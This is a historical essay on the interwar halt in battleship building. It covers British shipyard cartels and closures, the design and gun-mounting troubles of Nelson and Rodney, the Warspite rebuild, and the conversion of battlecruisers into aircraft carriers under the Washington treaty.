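The yards first responded to the shortage of orders by cutting prices. A typical cargo ship that cost more than £250,000 in 1920 was on offer for less than £60,000 by 1926. Because so many ships were already short of cargo, the lower prices attracted hardly any new business, and the yards only took work from one another. British yards had about 200 more slipways than in 1913, and naval orders had made up an estimated 40 per cent of their work at the wartime peak. The specialist warship yards now had to compete for merchant orders with firms that had never carried the cost of naval plant.

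Warships for foreign navies would have used that plant better. The Admiralty encouraged such sales, and the Treasury hoped they would make up for some of the cancelled British orders. But countries with large navies usually had their own shipyards, and most countries without a shipbuilding industry could not afford many ships. Foreign buyers could also turn to American and Japanese builders. Clydebank's most valuable overseas order of the decade, the two Australian cruisers, came from the British Empire.

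John Brown and Fairfield stayed with ships, but other firms tried making different products. Yarrow, a destroyer builder, survived by making land boilers, which were often more than half its production in the 1920s. Cammell Laird did well with railway carriages, and merged that business with Vickers' in 1929. Boilers and carriages suited these firms' existing skills and had buyers, but making them did not use the slipways or employ the people who worked there.

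Beardmore made the widest range of goods and had the worst results. By 1925 it was producing cars, motorcycles, diesel engines, locomotives and aircraft. Locomotives seemed a sensible choice for a heavy engineering firm that had made railway wheels and axles before the war. Between 1919 and 1921 Beardmore spent £241,499 on a department to build them at its Dalmuir yard. The railways soon finished replacing the engines they had lost or worn out in the war, and the company lost £77,389 on locomotive contracts between 1920 and 1922.

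### The Warshipbuilders' Committee

With their yards still short of work, the owners began to share out naval contracts in secret. In February 1926 senior men from the warship firms met at the Hotel Cecil in London, and they later formed the Warshipbuilders' Committee, a group of fifteen firms. The committee began with destroyers, which every member could build. The firms drew names from a hat to decide whose turn it was, agreed on a price about 10 per cent above cost, and let the chosen firm win the contract.

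This broke the rules on competitive tendering, but it served a purpose the Admiralty shared. If yards kept bidding below cost, only the most efficient would survive, and the navy would have fewer builders in an emergency. Peebles writes that the Admiralty helped draw up the destroyer rota in November 1926, while other historians have concluded that it knew nothing about the ring until the mid-1930s. Miller thinks Sir Ernle Chatfield, the admiral in charge of procurement, was probably involved in the first rota, and that the Admiralty lost track of what the firms were doing after that rota ended in 1929. He has to infer much of this because most of the surviving evidence is in the fire-damaged files of one member, Scott's of Greenock.

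At first the yards made little money from the arrangement. Clydebank lost £9,537 on two destroyers laid down in 1928. Peebles judges that the rota prevented ruinous competition and, for a time, kept every yard in business, but did not increase the total amount of work. From 1930 the members extended it to cruisers, aircraft carriers and larger auxiliary ships, brought in Harland and Wolff of Belfast, and used code names for some of the firms. Clydebank earned £87,000 on two destroyers it won four years after the loss-making pair.

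The bidding for new engines for the old battleship *Warspite* shows how the members set a price. Eight firms' honest estimates averaged about £407,900. The group added 10 per cent and told Parsons, a turbine maker, to bid £448,700. John Brown had the lowest estimate, £387,600, but had to bid about £459,000 so that Parsons would win. The group also gave the other losing firms prices to quote, with a note to "add hundreds", presumably so that the bids would not look suspiciously round.

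For the navy, the ring was a hidden and clumsy subsidy. It spread the available work across more yards than open competition would have done, which helped to preserve their workforces. But officials could not control which skills the money maintained, and sharing out destroyer orders gave workers no practice in fitting a battleship's armour.

### Paying yards to close

The shipbuilders' other scheme reduced capacity instead of preserving it. In February 1930 they set up a company, National Shipbuilders Security, to buy surplus yards, dismantle them and sell the land on condition that nobody built ships there, typically for 40 years. Its chairman was Sir James Lithgow, who owned a merchant shipyard at Port Glasgow with his brother. Forty-six firms, including almost all the members of the Warshipbuilders' Committee, agreed to pay the company 1 per cent of the price of every contract they took,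 and a subsidiary of the Bank of England supplied £1 million. By January 1932 the company had closed 82 building berths, which could have produced 491,000 tons of shipping.

Its first major purchase was Beardmore's yard at Dalmuir, which had built the battleship *Ramillies* during the war. After losing its battlecruiser order, the yard found so little work that its naval berths were empty by September 1923. The *Conte Biancamano* brought some relief in 1924, but the yard's only order the following year was a boat for carrying sewage sludge. The Admiralty gave it the cruiser *Shropshire* in 1926. Beardmore also won orders for two submarines, laid down in 1927, and set aside £35,252 for losses on them. In 1929 it offered the best price for two destroyers, but the Admiralty gave them to Hawthorn Leslie on the Tyne, where unemployment was higher.

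The Bank of England had by then put about £750,000 into Beardmore and taken control of the company. In 1930 the London treaty cancelled the battleships that Beardmore might have hoped to build at Dalmuir from 1931. National Shipbuilders Security bought the yard that year for £209,000, although its scrap value was barely £30,000. Beardmore kept its Parkhead steelworks, but Dalmuir's thirteen berths, which had an annual capacity of more than 100,000 tons, closed. Miller found that Britain's need for the yard's naval plant played no part in the discussions about the sale. The Admiralty wanted spare capacity for a future war, while the firms that paid for the scheme wanted fewer competitors.

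Palmers at Jarrow, on the Tyne, had built the battleship *Resolution*. Its works were unusually self-contained, with blast furnaces and an engine works next to the shipyard, according to *Palmers Shipbuilding Works*, an entry in the local heritage record Sitelines. Orders for one cruiser and some destroyers could not support a site of that size once merchant orders disappeared. The works closed in 1933, National Shipbuilders Security bought the yard, and demolition followed in 1935. Around 70 per cent of the local workforce was unemployed by early 1933, according to Tyne Built Ships, a website on the river's shipbuilding history. A steel foundry and a shipbreaking business later used parts of the site but employed far fewer people. Vickers-Armstrongs reopened Palmers' neighbouring yard at Hebburn for repairs in 1934, but Jarrow itself no longer built new ships on which boys could learn the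 trade.

In November 1936, days after unemployed men from Jarrow had marched to London, an MP asked whether anything prevented Admiralty work at the yard. Sir Samuel Hoare, the minister responsible for the navy, replied that a covenant restricted the use of the site, according to Hansard (1936), the record of parliamentary debates. The yard's dismantling was by then a larger obstacle. Hansard's *Shipbuilding Palmers Works Jarrow* records that Churchill, who took over Hoare's old post at the outbreak of war, could offer no hope of reopening yards that were "now totally dismantled". The only important part of the site to return to use was its dry dock, which the Hebburn yard restored in May 1941 to repair escort vessels, according to Tyne Built Ships.

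It is less certain whether the closures left Britain short of shipyards. Early in the war, the minister of shipping told Parliament that restrictions on closed yards would not limit his building programme (Hansard, *Shipbuilding Capacity*). He was defending the government's position and talking about merchant ships. But the evidence suggests that Britain had enough yards for battleships too, since five private yards laid down one each in 1937, after Dalmuir and Jarrow had closed. Three of the five, John Brown, Fairfield and Swan Hunter, had lost battlecruiser orders in 1921. They still had berths long enough for a battleship, but many of the workers they now needed had spent years in other jobs or out of work.

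## British battleship design between 1922 and 1936

Unlike armour makers, ship designers could keep learning without new orders. During the halt the Admiralty's designers studied shell damage to old ships, drew battleships that nobody built, designed cruisers and rebuilt part of the existing fleet. But only two new battleships entered service, the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*, so the designers had few chances to learn which of their new ideas failed at sea.

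### From the G3 to the *Nelson*

The two ships grew out of the G3 design for four battlecruisers, which the government suspended in November 1921. In its final form the G3 would have displaced about 48,000 tons, some 15 per cent more than the *Hood*, and carried nine 16-inch guns at 32 knots. According to Naval Gazing's *G3 and Nelson*, all three turrets stood forward of the engines to protect the magazines. The boilers' smoke ducts left large holes in the armoured deck, and with the usual layout a shell from ahead might have passed through them into the magazines near the stern.

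The treaty then made weight the main problem, since British designers had never worked to a fixed limit on displacement. They kept the nine 16-inch guns and the 14-inch side armour over the magazines, but cut the speed to 23 knots, which reduced the engine power from 160,000 horsepower to 45,000. They moved the turrets closer together so that less of the ship needed the thickest armour. They made the hull one deck deeper, which reduced the stresses on it and allowed a lighter structure. Stronger steel, aluminium fittings and a deck of Douglas fir instead of teak saved more weight, though the fir splintered when the guns fired over it.

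The designers also exploited the definition of standard displacement. Each side of the hull had a water-filled space behind an empty one, to absorb torpedo explosions. Britain claimed this water did not count towards the limit. It tried to hide the arrangement from other navies, but most of them noticed it. Filling the spaces added 2,870 tons and reduced speed by about a third of a knot.

The designers saved more weight than they needed to. According to NavWeaps, the finished *Nelson* was 1,500 tons below the treaty limit and the *Rodney* 1,100 tons below. Each of the *Nelson*'s gun mountings weighed between 1,464 and 1,485 tons, compared with 1,830 to 1,900 tons for those planned for the G3. Over three turrets that saved roughly 1,100 to 1,300 tons, so the *Nelson* might have been able to carry the heavier machinery, although it would also have needed more structure to support it. A navy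 building steadily could have used what it learned about weights in its next class, but Britain did not begin another battleship for fourteen years.

### The triple mountings

No British battleship had carried triple turrets before. The navy wanted a loading system that would stop flames spreading from a damaged turret to the magazines, as it believed had happened when three battlecruisers blew up at Jutland. Shells and propellant therefore passed through separate handling rooms with flash-tight doors. Nearly fifty mechanical interlocks on each gun prevented the crew from carrying out steps in the wrong order.

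Saving weight made this complicated system slower and more fragile. The G3 would have had an independent carriage to bring shells to each gun. On the *Nelson*, the carriages shared one ring, so all three guns had to load together even though they shot more accurately when the middle gun fired separately. NavWeaps gives a designed loading time of 30 seconds, but in practice each gun fired once every 60 to 65 seconds. In gunnery practices from 1928 to 1933, the two ships' yearly averages ranged from 1.53 to 1.90 salvos a minute, compared with 1.93 to 2.28 for ships with the older 15-inch guns.

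The mountings also kept breaking down:

| Date | Fault or repair |
|---|---|
| July 1927 | Inspectors find that the track under the turrets is cutting into the rollers; the navy limits turning speed |
| October 1929 | Engineers finish fitting extra vertical rollers to both ships, which cures the problem |
| 1932–34 | Hydraulic rammers replace wire-driven ones in the shell handling rooms |
| May 1934 | *Nelson* fires sixteen rounds from every gun in one long test for the first time, with several breakdowns |
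| July 1935 | Inspectors find cracked gun slides in both ships |
| 1936 | After repeated failures, the navy disconnects the drives that feed shells into the hoists; three extra men in each turret do the job by hand |
| 1938 | Four further changes are still only under consideration |
| 1939 | Engineers have cured most of the faults |

The repairs took about twelve years. The navy had also owned the ships for nearly seven years before it tested the guns with the sustained firing that a battle would require. But the mountings could work well with a practised crew, and in October 1929 one turret fired 33 consecutive rounds without mishap. Captain Thomas Binney, who commanded the *Nelson* until 1930, called her main armament "a very marked advance" on that of earlier battleships.

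In May 1941 the *Rodney* fired 380 rounds at the German battleship *Bismarck*. One of her guns failed to fire in eleven salvos and then jammed for the rest of the action. NavWeaps still judges her guns more reliable against the *Bismarck* than the new 14-inch guns of the *King George V* and the *Prince of Wales*. But the navy had spent about twelve years repairing the *Rodney*'s mountings, while those of the *Prince of Wales* were barely finished.

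These faults are poor evidence that skills were lost during the halt. The mountings were already on order for the G3, and the men who redesigned them had just worked through the industry's busiest years to that point. The halt prevented the next class of ships, in which the same designers could have corrected their mistakes.

The guns suffered from a poor choice of shell. One version of the design had a 2,330-pound shell, but the Director of Naval Ordnance, who was responsible for the navy's guns, concluded from inadequate trials that a lighter, faster shell would penetrate better when it struck armour at an angle, so the navy adopted a 2,048-pound shell. Later trials contradicted this theory, and the guns proved only slightly better against armour than the 15-inch guns of earlier ships, with worse accuracy and shorter barrel life. In the early 1930s ordnance officers proposed a 2,250-pound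 shell, but the navy could not afford it. The building holiday did not cause the original mistake or the shortage of money that prevented the navy from correcting it.

### Trials and paper designs

The navy used some of the old battleships it had to scrap as full-size targets. It had already fired at a surrendered German battleship, the *Baden*, in 1921. In January 1925 it sank the *Monarch*, which Britain had to give up under the Washington treaty, and in 1931 it fired on the *Emperor of India*, given up under the London treaty. In the 1931 trial a shell passed under the side armour and caused serious damage inside. The *Nelson*'s side armour, which was sloped and inside the hull, did not reach far below the waterline, so the designers of the *King George V* put that ship's side armour on the outside and extended it deeper. In the mid-1930s the navy also built a full-size section of a new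 torpedo defence, known as Job 74, and set off explosive charges against it.

Naval research had more money than before the war, although the Treasury and its advisers wanted to cut it. The navy spent about £53,000 on scientific services in 1913–14 and planned to spend £449,000 in 1921–22. In February 1922 a committee of businessmen under Sir Eric Geddes, seeking savings across government, recommended halving the £400,000 requested for the following year. The Spectator (1922) reported that the Admiralty said this would end the research work. Even the reduced sum would have been almost four times what the navy spent before the war.

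In the late 1920s the designers also prepared studies for the battleships due in 1931, with guns ranging from 12 to 16 inches. Some of the smaller designs were for use in negotiations, because Britain hoped to persuade other powers to accept cheaper battleships. At the 1930 conference it proposed a limit of 25,000 tons and 12-inch guns. Britain also built an experimental 12-inch gun, the Mark XIV, and NavWeaps traces one feature of the later 14-inch guns to it.

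These studies kept designers in practice at balancing speed, armour and guns. But a paper study stops long before engineers draw each shaft and valve, so designers could not learn from it whether a hoist would jam or whether a finished turret would weigh what they expected. Nearly all the faults in the *Nelson*'s mountings were of this kind.

Designers learned more from cruisers, because shipyards actually built them. The 10,000-ton treaty limit required the same careful control of weight as the battleship limit, and the ships were complex. In 1925 the government told Parliament that its latest cruiser contained more miles of electrical wiring than the greatest pre-war battleship. But designing cruisers did not involve thick side armour or machinery to handle shells weighing almost a ton.

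### Rebuilding the *Warspite*

Reconstruction filled part of that gap. Portsmouth dockyard rebuilt the *Warspite*, completed in 1915, between 1934 and 1937 for about £2.4 million, roughly a third of the price of the *Nelson*. Six large boilers replaced twenty-four old ones, and new geared turbines replaced the original engines. The new machinery was about 1,500 tons lighter and slightly more powerful. At almost 24 knots, the ship burned about 27 tons of oil an hour instead of 41.

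The designers used the saved weight for protection and weapons. They thickened the deck to 5 inches over the magazines and 3.5 inches over the engines, and added anti-aircraft guns. They kept the turrets but raised the guns' maximum elevation from 20 to 30 degrees. Together with a better-shaped shell, this increased the range from about 23,000 yards to 32,000. Britain had protested when the Americans increased the elevation of their guns in the 1920s.

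The *Warspite* shows that potential built up during the halt. Better boilers and turbines allowed an old hull to carry more armour without losing speed, and they could do the same for a new ship. The reconstruction also gave naval architects and dockyard workers practice with battleship engines and deck armour. However, the ship kept its old turrets, so nobody had to design a new heavy gun mounting. Full reconstruction also started late, and of the three ships that followed the *Warspite*, only the *Renown* entered the dockyard before the halt ended.

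### Who held the knowledge

The Royal Corps of Naval Constructors, the government's naval architects, designed British warships. Many of its members began as dockyard apprentices and won places through competitive examinations. Charles Lillicrap, for example, became an apprentice shipwright at Devonport at fourteen and a constructor cadet in 1906. He became known for his cruiser designs in the 1920s and became head of the Corps in 1944. The Corps could keep him at work through the halt in battleship building because the government paid his salary whatever kind of ship he was designing.

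D'Eyncourt, who had led the design of the G3 and the *Nelson*, retired in 1924. Sir William Berry succeeded him, followed by Sir Arthur Johns in 1930 and Sir Stanley Goodall in 1936. All three had joined the Corps before the First World War, so those in charge of the next battleships had experience from before the halt.

The Admiralty's headquarters also remained much larger than before the war:

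| Date | Headquarters staff |
|---|---|
| July 1914 | 2,072 |
| October 1925 | 3,328 |
| October 1927 | 3,195 |
| 1929–30 | 2,932 |

The figures for 1914 and 1925 come from Hansard (1925), the 1927 figure from Hansard's *Personnel and Admiralty Staff*, and the last from an MP's question in Hansard (1930). They include clerks, messengers and people who issued war medals, so they are only a rough guide to the number of designers. In 1925 the department for guns, ammunition, torpedoes and mines was nearly two and a half times its 1914 size. Ministers said it had been badly understaffed before the war and that weapons had become more complex. They were defending their budget against MPs who wanted cuts, but there is no sign in the figures that the Admiralty was closing its technical departments.

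Figures for the Corps itself are weaker. In the early 1920s Lieutenant-Commander Joseph Kenworthy, an MP, alleged in the Commons that the number of naval constructors had risen by 400 per cent or more, and the minister neither confirmed nor denied it (Hansard). There is better evidence that the design office was busy. In May 1925 the Admiralty borrowed draughtsmen from the dockyards for "some design work" (Hansard, 1925). By then the only new battleships had been under construction for more than two years.

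Private firms, rather than the Corps, designed some parts of a ship. Drawing offices at Elswick and Barrow worked out the details of heavy gun mountings under the supervision of naval ordnance officers. Both offices belonged to Vickers-Armstrongs after 1927. Specialist firms such as Parsons designed turbines under the supervision of the navy's Engineer-in-Chief. The engine designers had customers throughout the halt, but after the *Rodney* the mounting designers had cruiser turrets to work on and no new battleships.

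### How much the halt explains

David K. Brown, a former naval constructor who wrote several histories of British warship design, thought people often exaggerated the effects of low funding. The firing trials, the growth in technical staff and the *Warspite*'s new engines support him, at least for hulls and armour. However, Brown was judging the work of the Corps he had belonged to. Some naval equipment did fall behind, though the halt in battleship building does not fully explain why.

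The boilers of the *King George V* worked at about 400 pounds per square inch, when American designers were using nearly 600 and some British power stations had already passed 400. The navy had tried 500 in the destroyer *Acheron*, completed in 1931, but dropped the experiment after the ship had mechanical trouble. Britain was building cruisers and destroyers throughout these years and could have kept testing better machinery in them. Its engineers and their suppliers were cautious, and a battleship order would not necessarily have changed that.

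The navy also made a poor choice in anti-aircraft fire control. Its High Angle Control System required operators to estimate an aircraft's speed and direction, and was designed for aircraft flying straight and level, which dive bombers did not do. The navy had people who could build complicated instruments, since it had put an advanced new computer for firing at ships into the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*. Cruisers also used the High Angle system, so the navy had many chances to test and improve it without building a battleship.

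The evidence that design skills eroded is strongest for heavy gun mountings. The drawing offices designed no new battleship turrets between those of the *Nelson* and those of the *King George V*, whose 14-inch mountings also failed in action in 1941. But lost practice may not be the whole explanation. Cruisers' 8-inch mountings gave trouble in the 1920s, even though the offices were designing them regularly. This was partly because the navy wanted guns that could fire at both ships and aircraft. British naval officers had been asking for very complicated mountings since before the building holiday began.

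## Battlecruisers and battleships turned into aircraft carriers

A few shipyards spent much of the 1920s working on hulls as large as any battleship's, while the makers of heavy gun mountings waited for work. The Washington treaty let navies turn some capital ships into aircraft carriers, which launch and land planes on a long flat deck. The United States, Japan, Britain and France converted seven ships. People often cite these ships to argue that the treaty brought about the rise of the carrier, which replaced the battleship as the most important warship during the Second World War.

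### The quotas and the conversion clause

The treaty limited total carrier tonnage to 135,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). No carrier could exceed 27,000 tons, carry a gun larger than 8 inches, or have more than ten guns above 6 inches. According to Naval Gazing (2018), the gun limits were meant to stop a navy from building a battleship with a flight deck and calling it a carrier.

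Article IX allowed each navy two carriers of up to 33,000 tons, either new or converted from finished or unfinished ships. These counted towards the navy's total carrier tonnage and could each have no more than eight of the larger guns. Apart from such conversions, the treaty prohibited navies from returning condemned ships to naval use. It also classed every carrier built or under construction in November 1921 as experimental, so its owner could replace it at any age.

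Under the rules, a ship of 10,000 tons or less did not count as a carrier, and Japan planned the small carrier *Ryūjō* to use this loophole. The London treaty of 1930 closed it and, according to NavWeaps, also banned landing decks on existing capital ships.

### Why an unfinished battlecruiser was worth keeping

A carrier needs a long hull to hold its flight deck. It also needs high speed to keep up with the fleet and to create the wind over the deck that helps planes take off. Battlecruisers were already long and fast. The first American carrier, the *Langley*, was a converted coal ship that could make only 15.5 knots, too slow to accompany even the old battleships. The six battlecruisers of the *Lexington* class, which American yards had begun in 1920 and 1921, were designed for 33 knots.

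American designers had wanted a large, fast carrier before the conference met. The Naval Historical Center's *Aircraft Carrier Preliminary Design Drawings* lists five designs for new carriers from November 1920 to September 1921. They ranged from 25,500 to 39,000 tons, and the fastest would have made almost 35 knots. Congress had not paid for any of them. When Hughes called for a conference in July 1921, the senior officers on the General Board, which advised the navy secretary, realised that the battlecruisers were likely to be cancelled. Designers studied how to turn one into a carrier or even an Atlantic liner.

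They estimated that a new carrier would cost $27.1 million and a conversion $22.4 million, on top of $6.7 million already spent on the hull. That $6.7 million was gone either way, so converting would save $4.7 million a ship, or about 17 per cent, even though the total spent on each converted ship would be $2 million more than the cost of a new one. These figures were for one of the less advanced hulls, and finishing a more advanced one should have cost less. Scrapping recovered almost nothing. In 1923 the navy sold the four battlecruisers it did not convert for a total of about $233,000.

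The 1922 estimates were much too low. The *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* cost about $45 million each, roughly the estimated price of a conversion and a new carrier combined. This weakens the argument that the ships were cheap, but it does not prove that conversion was the wrong choice, because a new carrier might also have run over budget.

Conversion also had drawbacks. The designers expected a converted battlecruiser to be half a knot slower than a new carrier, with 16 per cent less hangar space and a narrower deck at the stern, where planes landed. But they also expected it to have better protection against torpedoes and more room for bombs.

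### *Lexington* and *Saratoga*

The navy chose the two hulls that were furthest along. The New York Shipbuilding Corporation had laid down the *Saratoga* at Camden, New Jersey, in September 1920, and had finished about 35 per cent of her when the navy suspended work in February 1922. The *Lexington*, at the Fore River yard in Quincy, Massachusetts, was about a quarter complete. Rickard (2022), in *USS Saratoga (CC-3), 8 March 1922*, reproduces a photograph taken after the order to stop work. It shows one of the *Saratoga*'s barbettes, the armoured cylinders that support the turrets, standing on her deck, no longer needed.

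The yards kept the ships' lower hulls and engines but replaced most of their battlecruiser features. They extended the sides up to an 866-foot flight deck with a hangar beneath it, and put the bridge and a huge funnel on the right-hand side.

| Feature | Battlecruiser design | Carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Main guns | Eight 16-inch | Eight 8-inch |
| Thickest turret armour | 11 inches | 0.75 inches |
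| Conning tower (armoured command post) | 12 inches | About 2 inches |
| Side armour | 5 to 7 inches thick, 17 feet high | 5 to 7 inches thick, 9 feet 4 inches high |
| Engine power | 180,000 horsepower | 180,000 horsepower |
| Normal displacement | 43,500 tons | 38,830 tons |

The carrier's displacement in the table comes from Naval Historical Center's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2* (2008), which reproduces the conversion plan of February 1922. The same plan gives 33,000 tons by the treaty's measure, exactly the limit, but the designers expected nearly 36,000. They could have met the limit by removing half the engines, but this would have reduced the ships' speed by about 7 knots. Instead, the Americans claimed the 3,000-ton allowance for rebuilding old ships, although both ships were still under construction. No other signatory challenged them. In 1928 the navy estimated the *Lexington*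 at 35,689 tons and the *Saratoga* at 35,544. Official lists gave 33,000, with a footnote about the allowance.

The most unusual part of the *Lexington*-class ships was their turbo-electric drive. Conventional warships of the time used gears to connect the steam turbines to the propeller shafts, but American firms had trouble making geared turbines large enough for these ships. In the *Lexington* class, sixteen boilers supplied steam to four turbines, each of which turned a generator. Cables carried the current to eight electric motors, two on each propeller shaft. Because cables are easier to route than steam pipes, designers could put the motors far back in the ship, shorten the shafts and divide the machinery among more watertight compartments. The motors could also be reversed, so the ships did not need a separate turbine to go astern.

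The system was heavy and complicated, with motors about five times the size of any earlier ones, but it worked from the start. On trials in 1928, both ships exceeded 202,000 horsepower and reached about 34.5 knots. During a drought in the winter of 1929–30, the *Lexington* helped supply electricity to the city of Tacoma, Washington.

### The work the conversions supplied

The conversions occupied the yards at Camden and Quincy for about five years. Both yards launched their ships in 1925, and the navy commissioned the *Saratoga* on 16 November 1927 and the *Lexington* on 14 December, about seven years after work on the hulls began. The change of design caused part of the delay, but Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* also attributes it to tight naval budgets. Slow funding may have helped keep workers together for longer, though it postponed the ships' entry into service.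 The private yard at Newport News, Virginia, and the navy's own yard at Philadelphia each lost two battlecruisers and did not receive a conversion.

A conversion gave the trades that built hulls and engines almost as much work as a new battlecruiser. Platers and riveters worked on a hull 850 feet long at the waterline. General Electric built and installed one of the most powerful sets of ship's machinery in the world. Naval architects had to work out how to strengthen a hull beneath a flight deck and how to balance a funnel and gun turrets all on one side. In the end, the crew had to keep more than a thousand tons of fuel unburned in the left-hand tanks as a counterweight.

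Armour firms gained less from the conversions. The carriers still needed side plates up to 7 inches thick, but these covered little more than half the height planned in the original design. The carriers did not need the thick plate for turrets and barbettes, and nobody built a 16-inch turret for either ship. The navy had already made 71 of the 16-inch guns intended for these battlecruisers and a class of cancelled battleships, but it never put any of them to sea. Each carrier had four 8-inch turrets, but gun factories would have had practice with this kind of weapon anyway because cruisers carried it. The conversions therefore helped most to preserve hull and engine skills, which were already the easiest to preserve.

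### The Japanese, British and French conversions

Japan chose to convert two unfinished battlecruisers, the *Akagi* at Kure and the *Amagi* at Yokosuka. On 1 September 1923, the earthquake that destroyed much of Tokyo and Yokohama damaged the *Amagi*'s hull too badly to repair. The treaty had taken effect only two weeks earlier, and the unfinished battleship *Kaga* was still awaiting disposal, so the navy converted her at Yokosuka instead. As a battleship, she had a shorter hull and less engine power than the *Akagi*, which made her about 5 knots slower.

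Japan declared each ship at 26,900 tons, just under the ordinary limit for a carrier, which allowed each to carry ten 8-inch guns instead of eight. Both ships were actually heavier. They first had three flight decks, stacked at the bow, so that planes could take off from different levels at once. As aircraft became heavier and needed a longer run, the lower decks became useless. The navy rebuilt both ships with a single long deck in the 1930s, which gave Japanese yards a second round of work on the same hulls.

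Britain had no half-built battlecruiser worth converting, because the yards had barely begun the G3s when the government suspended them. It instead converted the *Courageous* and the *Glorious*, fast, lightly armoured ships from 1916–17 with four 15-inch guns each. Neither ship was on the treaty's list of capital ships that Britain could keep. Devonport, a royal dockyard, completed both conversions at about £2 million each, and the private yards that had lost the G3s gained nothing from the work. The navy stored the ships' 15-inch turrets and later fitted them to a new battleship.

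France converted the *Béarn*, a battleship it had begun in 1914 and launched unfinished in 1920. She kept a battleship's modest engines and could make only 21.5 knots, too slow to work with fast ships. Italy had the same right to convert ships but did not use it.

| Ships | Original type | Condition before conversion | In service as carriers | Speed (knots) | Aircraft planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
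| *Lexington*, *Saratoga* | Battlecruisers | A quarter to a third complete | 1927 | 34 | 78 |
| *Akagi* | Battlecruiser | On the slipway | 1927 | 32 | 60 |
| *Kaga* | Battleship | Launched but unfinished | 1928 | 27 | 60 |
| *Courageous*, *Glorious* | Light battlecruisers | Complete, with war service | 1928 and 1930 | 30 | 48 |
| *Béarn* | Battleship | Launched but unfinished | 1927 | 21 | About 40 |

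### The attack on the Panama Canal

The American navy tested its plans in large annual exercises called Fleet Problems. The ninth, in January 1929, was the first to include the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. The Black side had to disable the Panama Canal and the Blue side had to defend it. Each had one of the new carriers, and Blue also had land-based army and navy planes. The *Langley* had broken down and could not take part.

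Admiral William Pratt, who commanded Black, planned to take his main force south towards the Galapagos Islands and approach the canal from an unexpected direction, but the navy could not afford enough fuel to send all his destroyers that way. Pratt accepted a suggestion from Rear Admiral Joseph Reeves, who commanded the fleet's aircraft, to send only the *Saratoga* and one cruiser, the *Omaha*, which could cover the last stretch at high speed in the dark.

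On 25 January Blue's battle plan went wrong when the *Lexington*, after a false report of where Black's battleships were, began launching an attack while they were only 15 miles away, hidden by a squall. The battleships came into view and opened fire on her. By the rules she should have been sunk, but the umpires wanted to keep her in the exercise and ruled that she was badly damaged and could make only 18 knots. That evening the *Saratoga* met a Blue cruiser, the *Detroit*, and "sank" her with gunfire. Because the *Omaha* was short of fuel, the umpires made the *Detroit* change sides and escort the *Saratoga*. The *Detroit* kept secretly reporting the *Saratoga*'s position to Blue, against the rules, but the damaged *Lexington* was too slow to catch up.

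The *Saratoga* began launching 70 planes at 5:48 the next morning, about 140 miles from the canal's southern entrance. They reached the locks at about seven o'clock and surprised the defenders. The umpires ruled that the planes had destroyed two sets of locks and put the canal out of use. Blue shot down none of the attackers, though several ran short of fuel and had to land and surrender.

Blue battleships then found Reeves's *Saratoga* in fog and "sank" her, and soon afterwards a submarine did the same. The umpires let her continue, and later in the exercise the two carriers fought each other with their 8-inch guns at a range of about 9 miles.

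Senior officers disagreed about what this meant. Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the whole fleet, thought the carriers had been put in too much danger. Pratt thought disabling the canal was worth losing a carrier. An umpire's ruling could not show what the bombs of 1929 would have done to a concrete lock, and the army had only a few fighters in the air. But the exercise did show that a single ship could launch 70 planes before dawn and send them to a distant target, which no other American ship except the *Lexington* could have done.

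Commander Eugene Wilson, who had served on Reeves's staff, later called the raid "the first step" towards the carrier task forces of the Pacific war, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. In a later exercise in the Caribbean, planners treated a carrier with its cruisers and destroyers as a complete striking force, according to Naval Aviation News. Through the 1930s, however, most admirals still expected battleships to decide a war, with carriers scouting ahead and attacking enemy carriers.

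### *Ranger* and the carriers that followed

The next American carrier, the *Ranger*, did not benefit from these lessons. The *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* officially took up 66,000 of the 135,000 tons in the American quota, which left 69,000. Planners in the 1920s had no experience with large carriers and wanted as many flight decks as possible. They divided the remaining tonnage among five ships of 13,800 tons each, and this figure became the basis for the *Ranger*. Designers had been sketching small carriers of 10,000 and 13,000 tons since 1923. The navy had already settled the *Ranger*'s size when Congress approved her in February 1929, only weeks after the attack on the canal.

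The *Ranger* entered service in 1934 at about 14,500 tons. She could carry almost as many planes as the *Lexington*, but she could make only 29 knots and had little protection against torpedoes. By then officers had learned from the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* that speed and size mattered, and the navy had dropped its plan for four more ships like the *Ranger*. The *Yorktown* and the *Enterprise*, which entered service in 1937 and 1938, displaced about 20,000 tons each and could make over 32 knots. They left less than 15,000 tons of the quota, so the *Wasp*, which entered service in 1940, had to be small again. None of these four carriers had 8-inch guns, and the navy removed those on the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* in early 1942.

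Officers learned from the conversions that large carriers worked best, but the converted ships took up almost half of the tonnage that the navy could have used to build more large carriers.

### Did the treaty cause the rise of the carrier?

The U.S. Navy's own history calls the treaty's encouragement to convert hulls "perhaps unintended". The treaty also gave the navy a carrier tonnage to build up to. In February 1922, two weeks after the signing, Rear Admiral William Moffett, the head of the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, told a House committee that without the full allowance of carriers the navy would be worth as much as "a second-best poker hand", according to Patriots Point's *USS Lexington, CV-2, Commissioned 1927*. The treaty also barred the United States from fortifying its bases in the western Pacific. To make up for this, the navy's professional head, Admiral Edward Eberle, recommended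 in 1925 that it put more emphasis on carrier aviation, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. He also asked for modernised battleships, long-range submarines and more cruisers.

But navies were building carriers before the treaty. Britain had completed the *Argus*, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, in 1918, and both Britain and Japan were building new carriers when the conference opened. Congress created the Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921, as Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Saratoga CV-3* notes, and yard workers were already converting the *Langley* into a carrier. The treaty also restricted carrier size, and the largest American design of 1921 exceeded the new limit for an ordinary carrier by 12,000 tons.

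To be effective, even a large carrier needed better aircraft, which the treaty did not limit, and crews who handled them well. Reeves made his most important changes on the slow *Langley*, before either of the big ships was ready. His crew eventually raised the number of planes the ship could operate from about fourteen to about forty by parking planes on the flight deck instead of storing them all below, and by speeding up launches and landings. Some experienced pilots thought this was dangerous, but it became the standard American method. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* makes a similar argument about American carriers in the Second World War, that an organisation has to learn how to use the possibilities new technology creates.

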